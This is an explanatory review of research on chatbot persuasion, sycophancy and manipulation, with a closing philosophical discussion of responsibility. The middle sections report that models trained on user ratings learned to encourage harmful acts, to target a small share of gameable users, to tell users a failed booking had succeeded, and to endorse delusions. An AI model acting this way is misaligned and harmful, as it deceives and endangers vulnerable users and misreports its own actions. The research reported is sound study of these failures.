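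The chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the research, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

Giving the model information about each person added less than half a point. This counts against the amplification claim, because if chatbots persuaded people mainly by finding and strengthening what each of them already wanted, knowing more about them should have helped a lot.

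*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. These conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates more than video advertisements typically do. But as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign.

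### Beliefs or preferences?

A preference for one policy over another depends on both desires and beliefs. Suppose a voter wants shorter hospital waits and opposes a reform because she thinks it would lengthen them. A chatbot gives her figures suggesting that the reform would shorten waits, and she now supports it. Her policy preference has reversed, but she still wants shorter waits.

Much of the political persuasion probably works this way, since adding facts persuaded people more than appealing to their values did. The chatbots may have influenced the choice of books similarly, if their caveats led readers to expect less of the unsponsored titles.

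A chatbot can change people's beliefs about facts without clearly changing their views on policy. In a pilot experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that the researchers had told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides. People who heard the one-sided case became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people (by 0.18 standard deviations) and that scientists consider social media harmful (by 0.19). Their support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.05, which may be chance.

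Researchers could separate the two by correcting a chatbot's false claims and checking whether support for its position disappears. If it does, the chatbot changed a belief. If people accept the correction but keep their new position, the chatbot changed more than a belief.

It may not matter much for the amplification claim which one the chatbot changed. The voter has no new desire, and the chatbot did not strengthen an old one, yet she now ranks the policies differently because of it. A company could truthfully deny having created any desire in her. But the conclusions usually drawn from the claim don't follow here, because they require a system to leave people's rankings unchanged.

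### How long the changes last

Most of the effect of a political conversation fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. A research summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. In the pilot on social media, the overall effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, by which point the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

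These figures measure the effect that remains after people stop talking to the chatbot. Someone who uses one every day might be persuaded again before the earlier effect has worn off. Nobody has yet checked whether the preferences for AI company in the two month-long trials last through a few months without it. If they did, that would be the best evidence that the chatbots had created a lasting desire.

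### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all the political experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. To test what happens without this arrangement, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant with the features of a commercial one and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

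One group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The assistant was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

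Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. Mentions would have been even rarer without the researchers' intervention. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to give the assistant more chances to bring it up. They had also chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money. By comparison, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration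 in 0.3%.

But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had the same effect as the open conversation, opinions would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more often, but their opinions moved no further. A brief aside in a conversation about something else is weak persuasion. The sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

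Trying this would also have a downside for the company, because people in the hidden-persuasion group found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Arguing harder or more often might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to notice.

This is strong evidence that a secret instruction to a popular chatbot would not quickly convert its users on a chosen political issue. A company might persuade more users by training the model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try. They expected the effect to be even smaller on a more polarized issue. A one-percentage-point effect could decide a close election, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that an effect of that size exists.

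The result applies less well to shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book has already raised the subject, so a seller doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research or compare products. In the group where their chatbot only listed sponsored books first, the lack of an instruction to sell protected most participants.

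Even that protection may be missing with companionship. The open-ended group in the 28-day trial came closest to everyday use, since its members could talk to ChatGPT about anything. Fewer than one in ten of their conversations were about emotional support, yet the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 24.9% to 34.4%.

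## What chatbots learn from being rewarded for user approval

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers wrote the chatbot's aim into its instructions. But a chatbot can also learn to influence people when nobody has told it to. If developers train it on users' ratings, and some replies earn better ratings by changing what users do or believe, the ratings create an incentive to influence users, though the chatbot may or may not learn to do so.

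In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots learn to manipulate and deceive users when they are trained on user feedback. They note that companies have good commercial reasons to train on ratings from users instead of paid reviewers, because users' ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

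### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained for safety. They had another model write about 128,000 opening situations, and then repeated these steps:

1. The model replies to simulated users in a new batch of situations.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten good examples and ten bad ones.
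4. The training method makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model returns to step 1, until its ratings stop rising.

The model's replies vary at random, so some are a little more encouraging than others. If those get higher ratings, the next version of the model is more encouraging, even though persuasion is not an explicit part of any training step. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

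### Encouraging a wish and tipping a decision

In the *therapy-talk* setting, the simulated user already wants to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and rewards the chatbot for supporting it. One user is a chef who gave up heroin after an overdose and is thinking of taking some to get through a food critic's visit. Before this training, the model hardly ever encouraged such behavior, but afterward it agreed that heroin helped his cooking and gave him permission to take it. On the most dangerous topics, the share of harmful replies to users who rewarded them rose to 100%.

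In *action-advice*, the user is undecided about doing something harmful. A transplant patient, for example, is wondering whether to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to take the harmful action, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether the user does. Users who take the action report a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It told the transplant patient that missing one dose wouldn't make a huge difference, and congratulated the patient afterwards.

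Therapy-talk fits the amplification claim well, because the chef wanted heroin before he asked. But he had also promised his wife to stay clean, and the chatbot selectively amplified one of his wishes by supporting it over the other.

Action-advice is harder to reconcile with the claim. The patient wanted to avoid side effects and to keep the organ, and had not decided which mattered more that day. The chatbot settled the question by not mentioning the risk of skipping the medicine. It added no basic desire and mainly affected the patient's beliefs, but a patient who would otherwise have taken the medicine now prefers to skip it. The removal test has an unusually clean baseline here because the chatbot can be compared with the same model before training. The objective test probably gives the same result, since a chatbot trained on ratings from transplant doctors would presumably have learned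 to stress the risk.

Neither setting shows a lasting change in what anyone wants, because the simulated users exist for only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues called the behaviour "feedback gaming" partly for this reason. They thought "tampering", used in earlier research, better suited deeper changes, such as those to a person's values.

### Finding the 2% who reward it

Most real people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers ran therapy-talk again with only 2% of users doing so. They called these users "gameable". The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the other users sensible advice.

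An invented example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose each user gives 10 points to the kind of reply they prefer and 2 points to the other kind, and 98 out of 100 users prefer sound advice.

| What the chatbot does | Points from the 98 | Points from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 | 4 | 984 |
| Encourages everyone | 196 | 20 | 216 |
| Tells the two groups apart | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

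Telling them apart scores best, but it raises the total by less than 2%, so a company that tracked only average approval could easily mistake it for an ordinary improvement.

The model could use notes in its memory to tell users apart. In one demonstration, two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo describe shouting at staff and family. The notes describe one as open to feedback about his anger, and the chatbot helps him look for the causes of that anger. The other believes the chatbot is infallible, and it tells him that his staff are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

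The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable and the groups otherwise differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to use colour. In another, both groups started with identical descriptions, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and with 20% of the rest, even though the rest had not rewarded it for doing so.

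In their summary of *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share. If so, a popular chatbot could learn from a minority much smaller than 2%.

### Remedies that partly worked

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This improved test results but did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. On one measure of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice, the original model scored 0.14. The therapy-talk model trained with safety examples scored 0.06, so it looked better than the original while still encouraging users to harm themselves. The version that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, according to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in the published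 version of the paper. General tests can miss such behaviour because they rarely include the cues that set it off.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no filter was clearly best. In therapy-talk, nearly everything that passed the filter was harmless or borderline, but the model still learned to be harmful. The researchers suggest that slightly more encouraging replies kept scoring higher than slightly less encouraging ones, and the model extrapolated from that pattern.

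In a third setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error, and it learned to tell users that the booking had worked. When filtering stopped this lie, the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of wanting the booking. For instance, it agreed with a film fan that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring.

When the researchers asked trained models to reason before answering, the reasoning occasionally included open talk of exploiting a user's weakness. Much more often, it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. One model recommended methamphetamine to someone whom thousands of doctors expected to die from it, because "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". An engineer reading this would find a bad argument but no stated intention to manipulate.

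### How far this carries over to real chatbots

The experiment used simulated users and an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is tiny by today's standards. Williams and colleagues concede that action-advice is unrealistic, because skipping medicine doesn't reliably make people happy. They got similar behaviour from several other small models. When they tried to train over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative, as the mathematical model suggests they can.

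The experiment shows that ratings can teach a safety-trained model to exploit people if some users reward it, but it did not measure how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues note that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a possible link, though it is based on only a handful of cases.

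Researchers can more easily test whether real people reward this kind of behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this question, and a longer version (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

Researchers measured sycophancy in eleven leading chatbot models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum's community had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

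In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't endorse it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise mend things. In letters to the other person, 75% of people with the non-sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. The effects on ratings were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

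People nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again. So real users do give at least some of the feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated. A company that trains on such ratings will tend to get more sycophancy, whether or not anyone there wants it.

People already like to think they are right, as a defender of the amplification claim can point out, but most presumably also want to stay on good terms with their friends. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which resembles the omissions in action-advice. However, the experiment had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the other chatbot talking people *into* apologizing, and we don't know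 how much each chatbot contributed.

### Harmful patterns in actual conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, using software that kept the chats private. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

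Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In around one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. In some of the worst conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Some of these users regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", so their cases fail the endorsement test.

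These are mostly measures of potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. The frequency rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of chats users chose to rate had changed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average rated conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to score replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they were, and it sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher. This evidence supports the worry about training on approval better than simulated users can. The researchers acknowledge that it could also mean many people simply like to hand over decisions. An adult who knowingly does that isn't necessarily worse off.

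In rare cases, the harm can be severe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romance or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

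Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the figures describe these conversations but don't measure how common such conversations are. There was also no comparison group, so the rate for other users of the same chatbots may not have been far below 80%.

### Worsened illness or new illness?

Delusions are a hard case for the amplification claim. David Sacks thought the problem behind "AI psychosis" existed before people used the AI, but families now dispute this in lawsuits.

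In several reports, the illness began before the chatbot played any part. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), drugs set off a man's psychosis, and the chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

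Other reported cases look more like new illness. In 2025, Pierre and colleagues described a single case as "new-onset" psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she had a crush on felt the same way, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived with delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, either of which might have contributed.

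Single cases can't settle how common each pattern is, and clinicians publish the striking ones. Searching medical records does better. Moore and colleagues mention a 2025 search of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. The most detailed search so far is Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, they found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They sorted them by the chatbot's role:

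| Chatbot's role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by endorsing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Became what the delusion was about | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Coauthor | Developed a harmful story together with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with psychosis who used chatbots harmlessly and about 29% of those whose delusions featured AI but who had no recorded chatbot use. This makes the count of 18 amplifiers and 3 catalysts weaker evidence for "only amplified" than it appears.

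The two findings are compatible because of how the researchers defined the categories. A patient counts as a catalyst case only if they were healthy before, and 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication. This definition excludes someone with treated anxiety who first became psychotic after months of using a chatbot, and someone who had a few odd ideas in the week before the chatbot began to endorse them. Both people would have been vulnerable already, but they might have avoided psychosis without the chatbot.

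Bergson and colleagues conclude that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That seems the most reasonable reading, but the numbers are small, and every patient came from mental health records, where previously healthy people are bound to be scarce. Chatbot use also appears in the records only if someone asked about it and wrote it down.

Nobody knows how many cases there are in the population. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. But many users of a service that size would have been ill anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how many of them the chatbot affected.

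### When each reinforces the other

Many clinicians now describe a feedback loop between users and chatbots. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* finds a recurring pattern in the reported cases, in which users move from practical questions to personal ones, the chatbot's agreement then strengthens a belief, and the stronger belief draws more agreement.

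A toy model shows why such a loop makes it hard to say who began it. Let u be how strongly a user holds an odd idea. The chatbot states the idea back at g times that strength, and the user then moves halfway towards the chatbot's version:

uₜ₊₁ = (uₜ + g·uₜ) / 2

Suppose u starts at 1.

| | Start | After 10 exchanges | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that overstates (g = 1.2) | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17.4 |
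| Chatbot that tones down (g = 0.8) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Suppose instead that the user starts with no such idea, and the chatbot introduces it at a strength of 2. The user moves halfway and reaches 1, and everything after that happens as before. Someone who met the user 30 exchanges later could not tell whether the user or the chatbot had introduced the idea, and in both cases nearly all of its final strength came from the loop.

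Real beliefs don't grow without limit, and people talk to others who may disagree with them. A chat log can also show who mentioned an idea first, but the first mention may have been a joke or an idle question, like a girl asking about past lives, and the log doesn't record what the user was thinking before. Without logs, it is even harder to tell where an idea came from. Moore and colleagues, who read the logs, found that users and chatbots had often created the delusions together, while Bergson and colleagues, who had only clinical notes, put no patient in the coauthor category.

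In the model, the outcome depends far more on g than on who introduced the idea. A vulnerable user with the second chatbot would have ended up with almost no trace of it. So it is more useful to ask what would have happened to the same person with a chatbot that disagreed more. This is the removal test with a different chatbot as the baseline.

Developers can change a chatbot's part in the loop without knowing who started it. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o, whose sycophancy OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusional ideas more often. But when *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

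## Moral responsibility for strengthened and for created desires

The Vanderbilt researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier for 18 of their 28 patients. The third premise of the amplification claim is that whoever only amplifies a desire bears little or no responsibility for the harm. Delusions are beliefs, not desires, but applying the same reasoning to them would largely clear the chatbots' makers of responsibility in those 18 cases.

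The premise seems plausible partly because it runs three questions together:

- How far is the user responsible for what they did?
- How far are the people who designed and run the system responsible?
- What kind of wrong did those people do? They may have caused harm, or they may have interfered with the user's control over their own motives.

Whether someone has tampered with a person's motives is a separate question from whether they are responsible for harm. A doctor who secretly hypnotizes a patient into liking broccoli may improve the patient's health, but the patient still has grounds for complaint. A barman who serves a driver her sixth whisky is partly responsible if she crashes, even though he has not tampered with anyone's motives.

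### Same harm, different origin

We can test whether the origin of a desire matters by comparing cases that are otherwise alike. Suppose two customers overdose on heroin from the same dealer, who knew that it causes an overdose in one user in ten. One customer was a student who had no interest in heroin until the dealer talked her into a first dose. The other was an addict who asked for it.

If the third premise were true, the dealer would be much less responsible for the addict's overdose than for the student's. This is hard to accept, because he knew the risk was the same and could have refused to supply either. He may answer that the addict would have bought heroin from somebody else. That might matter, but it concerns the baseline, and the same could be true of the student if her friends were about to offer her some.

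But if the student survives, she may have a new craving, which is a further harm and also interferes with her motives. The customers' own responsibility differs too. The amplification claim needs the addict to be more responsible than the student, but he is less responsible, because she could have refused fairly easily and he could not. A strong existing desire can make someone less responsible for acting on it, and a dealer who relies on this is exploiting him.

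A second pair of cases involves a cult. A recruiter persuades a stranger to join and, within a year, to give the group all her savings. The group's leader persuades a member who already gives a tenth of her income to give everything. Both women end up with nothing, as the recruiter and the leader knew they would. Few people would accept it as a defence that the leader only strengthened an existing devotion.

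Strengthening a desire may even do more damage than creating one. Metz (2025), in *Unlearning Agency*, draws on research suggesting that brainwashing doesn't work well for recruiting people but can be powerful for keeping existing members. His main example is Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members hoped to reach heaven by spaceship. It gave members written instructions on how large to make pancakes and how to cut them, and sent them out with partners who supervised every phone call. Metz argues that members stopped seeing themselves as able to make their own decisions. Many members of cults like this one had joined as ordinary adults, so the leaders did the worst damage to people who already wanted to belong.

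An existing desire can reduce an operator's responsibility. For example, suppose a girl will stop eating once her wish to be thin reaches a strength of 6, and a feed raises it to 7.

| Strength before the feed | What the feed did | Would she have stopped eating anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Originated the wish | No |
| 3 | Amplified it | No |
| 6.5 | Amplified it | Yes |

The company has some excuse in the last case, although the feed may have made that girl's illness worse. It has no such excuse for the girl who started at 3, because she would still be eating without the feed. Calling both cases "amplification" hides this difference.

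### Why blame doesn't have to add up

When Nick Clegg told Facebook's users to look in the mirror, his remark could easily be taken to mean that the more blame they accepted, the less was left for Facebook. That interpretation assumes there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each harm.

A man who drops a match in a barn and burns it down is fully responsible. Suppose a second man drops a match at the other end at the same moment, and either match would have been enough. The second match doesn't halve the first man's responsibility. If neither match would have been enough alone, each man is arguably less responsible than a lone arsonist, but only because his match did less. The same would be true if lightning had supplied the rest of the fire.

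De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, likewise see no need to assume that responsibility passes from the victim of manipulation to the manipulator. Compensation is different, because the payments are supposed to add up to the loss. This may be one reason people expect blame to add up as well.

A company and a user can therefore both be largely responsible for the same harm. Even proof that the user chose freely would not settle the company's responsibility.

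### Does the history of a desire matter?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's responsibility depends on how they came to have their desires. To see what their theories imply about feeds, suppose Owen, a 40-year-old, has watched a video feed every evening for a year and now hates journalists so much that he smashes a local reporter's window. In one version he had always disliked journalists, and in another he had never thought about them before he started watching.

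On Harry Frankfurt's view, only Owen's present state of mind matters. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts, neither of whom can stop. The unwilling addict wishes he had no craving, while the willing addict is glad to have one. Frankfurt held the willing addict responsible for taking the drug but not the unwilling one. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends this verdict on the grounds that the two addicts differ in how far their actions express who they are.

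Frankfurt applied this even to someone whom a manipulator has given a whole new character. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) quotes him as writing that it is "what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Frankfurt would hold Owen responsible for the window in both versions of the story if Owen is wholehearted in his hatred, but perhaps in neither if he is ashamed of it and struggles against it.

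A defender of the company can use Frankfurt's theory to blame Owen, but not to argue that it matters whether he hated journalists before he saw the feed. The theory is also about Owen's responsibility, and it doesn't excuse anyone who helped cause his hatred.

Alfred Mele's examples are meant to show that moral responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have their values. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells one about two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy and deliberately got rid of his remaining doubts about it. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values in her sleep and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values, and acts on it. Many people judge Chuck responsible but not Sally, although both wholeheartedly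 endorse their desire to kill.

McKenna compares this kind of view to how we classify burns. Two burns can look exactly alike, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. For Frankfurt, responsibility is more like weight, which doesn't depend on how an object came to have it.

Mele proposes, roughly, that people are not responsible for acting on values they cannot shed if they acquired those values through a process that bypassed their ability to assess them critically. Someone cannot shed a value, in Mele's sense, if they can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it over the period in question.

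A feed rarely works like Sally's psychologists. Owen had a year to check the videos' claims, talk to friends or close the app. He probably didn't know why he was shown each video, so the feed may have partly bypassed his judgment, but much of it remained intact.

Another of Mele's examples, which De Marco and Cyr also discuss, is closer to a feed. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge to snack, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from a message or arose normally, since Carl could have resisted either way.

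Carl presumably liked snacks already, so the manipulator only activated an existing desire. Carl is responsible for eating them, but the manipulator still wronged him by secretly working against his promise. The effect on Carl is small, about nine snacks in six months (180 urges × 0.05). If a company did the same to a million people, it would be responsible for about nine million snacks, even though each person could have resisted.

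John Christman also thinks history matters, but his test is whether the person would have resisted the process behind the desire. Owen might have objected if he had noticed that the feed was making him angrier because anger kept him watching, or he might have been grateful for the information. If he had always disliked journalists, he could equally object to a process that turned his dislike into hatred.

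Frankfurt, Mele and Christman would disagree about how responsible Owen is, but none of them makes his responsibility depend simply on whether the feed created his hatred or strengthened it.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for the more radical claim that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. In each of Pereboom's cases, which De Marco and Cyr summarize, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, such as responding to reasons and approving of the desire he acts on.

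- In the *button* case, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he would not have killed White without it.
- In the *program* case, they programmed him in advance to reason in this way.
- In the *upbringing* case, he learned to reason like this by growing up in an egoistic society.
- In the *ordinary* case, he came to reason like this in a deterministic world without any manipulators.

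The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between each case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
3. So he is not responsible in the ordinary case either.
4. The best explanation is that, in all four cases, causes beyond his control determined his decision.
5. If determinism is true, this applies to everyone, so compatibilism is false.

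The first premise rests on the intuition that Plum is not responsible, which counts against the amplification claim. If the neuroscientists had not pressed the button, Plum's reasoning would not have been "sufficiently egoistic" to lead him to kill. This suggests that he was already somewhat selfish and that they amplified his selfishness. If Plum is not responsible, then strengthening a motive a person already has can remove that person's responsibility.

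Compatibilists who accept the first premise have to reject the second by finding a relevant difference between the cases, which is called a *soft-line* reply. Mele's condition might supply one, since the button bypasses Plum's ability to assess his motives. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that such direct manipulation undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. The usual worry about soft-line replies is that Pereboom can change the example to remove the difference. For instance, if someone designed Plum before he was born, Plum had no abilities to bypass at the time.

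A *hard-line* reply rejects the first premise and says that Plum is responsible, or at least that nobody has shown he isn't. McKenna starts from the ordinary case, where an open-minded person should be undecided about Plum's responsibility. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should also be undecided about the button case. How convincing this is depends on which intuition one trusts more, and many people feel much surer about the button case than about determinism.

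McKenna has also suggested that people who are manipulated in adulthood are just as responsible for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things, because they are not responsible for their new characters. Something like this seems right for Owen. He is responsible for breaking the window, but less so for having become someone who would break it, though he has some responsibility for that too because he chose to watch every evening.

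Owen's year with the feed is most like Plum's upbringing, because it changed him gradually through what he saw. If Pereboom is right, Owen doesn't deserve blame for the window, and neither do the company's engineers and executives, because their decisions also had causes beyond their control. Pereboom's argument therefore can't shift blame from the company to its users. It also concerns only the blame people deserve just for having done wrong, so there could still be good reasons to make Owen pay for the window and to make the company change its feed.

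### A system that intends nothing

On theories like Mele's, a user's responsibility does not depend on whether anyone intended to change the user. Defenders of the company can object that the psychologists and neuroscientists in these examples mean to change their victims, whereas a recommender only raises a score. De Marco and Cyr, however, describe a change that nobody intended. Natalie, a woman as kind as Sally, wakes up with murderous values because of a strange electromagnetic storm, which bypassed her judgment as completely as the manipulators bypassed their victims' judgment.

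Other philosophers think it matters that another agent did the manipulating, and they may hold Natalie responsible. But some of these theories don't require an intention. De Marco and Cyr discuss Gideon Yaffe's example of a boy whose jailer raises him in a dark room so that he will never rebel against a monarch. If the boy began to develop differently, the jailer would bring him back on course, whereas a boy confined the same way by bad luck could stray. Yaffe says that the jailer limits the boy's freedom by tracking his development in this way, and that tracking need not involve an intention.

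A feed tracks its users. If Owen gets bored with videos about journalists, it tries other subjects until he is watching again. This brings him back to watching, but not necessarily to hating journalists. On Yaffe's account, the feed therefore limits his control over his evenings more than his control over his opinions. De Marco and Cyr doubt that continued monitoring can be the whole explanation, since Sally seems no more responsible if the psychologists die as soon as they implant her new values.

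The objection does not excuse the operator, because people intentionally chose the score, built the system and released it. They may not have intended to change anyone's desires, just as the barman did not intend the crash, but people are also responsible for unintended harm that they foresaw and could have prevented. Intention can make a wrong worse, as when someone designs a recommender to manipulate voters.

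### The responsibility gap

A more serious difficulty is that the people who build a learning system may not know what it will do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what such systems do. In one example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

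The argument has four main steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they can know about and control.
2. A machine that keeps learning depends partly on its surroundings, so its makers cannot fully predict or control its behaviour.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works and need not be anyone's fault.
4. Society can't realistically do without these machines, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

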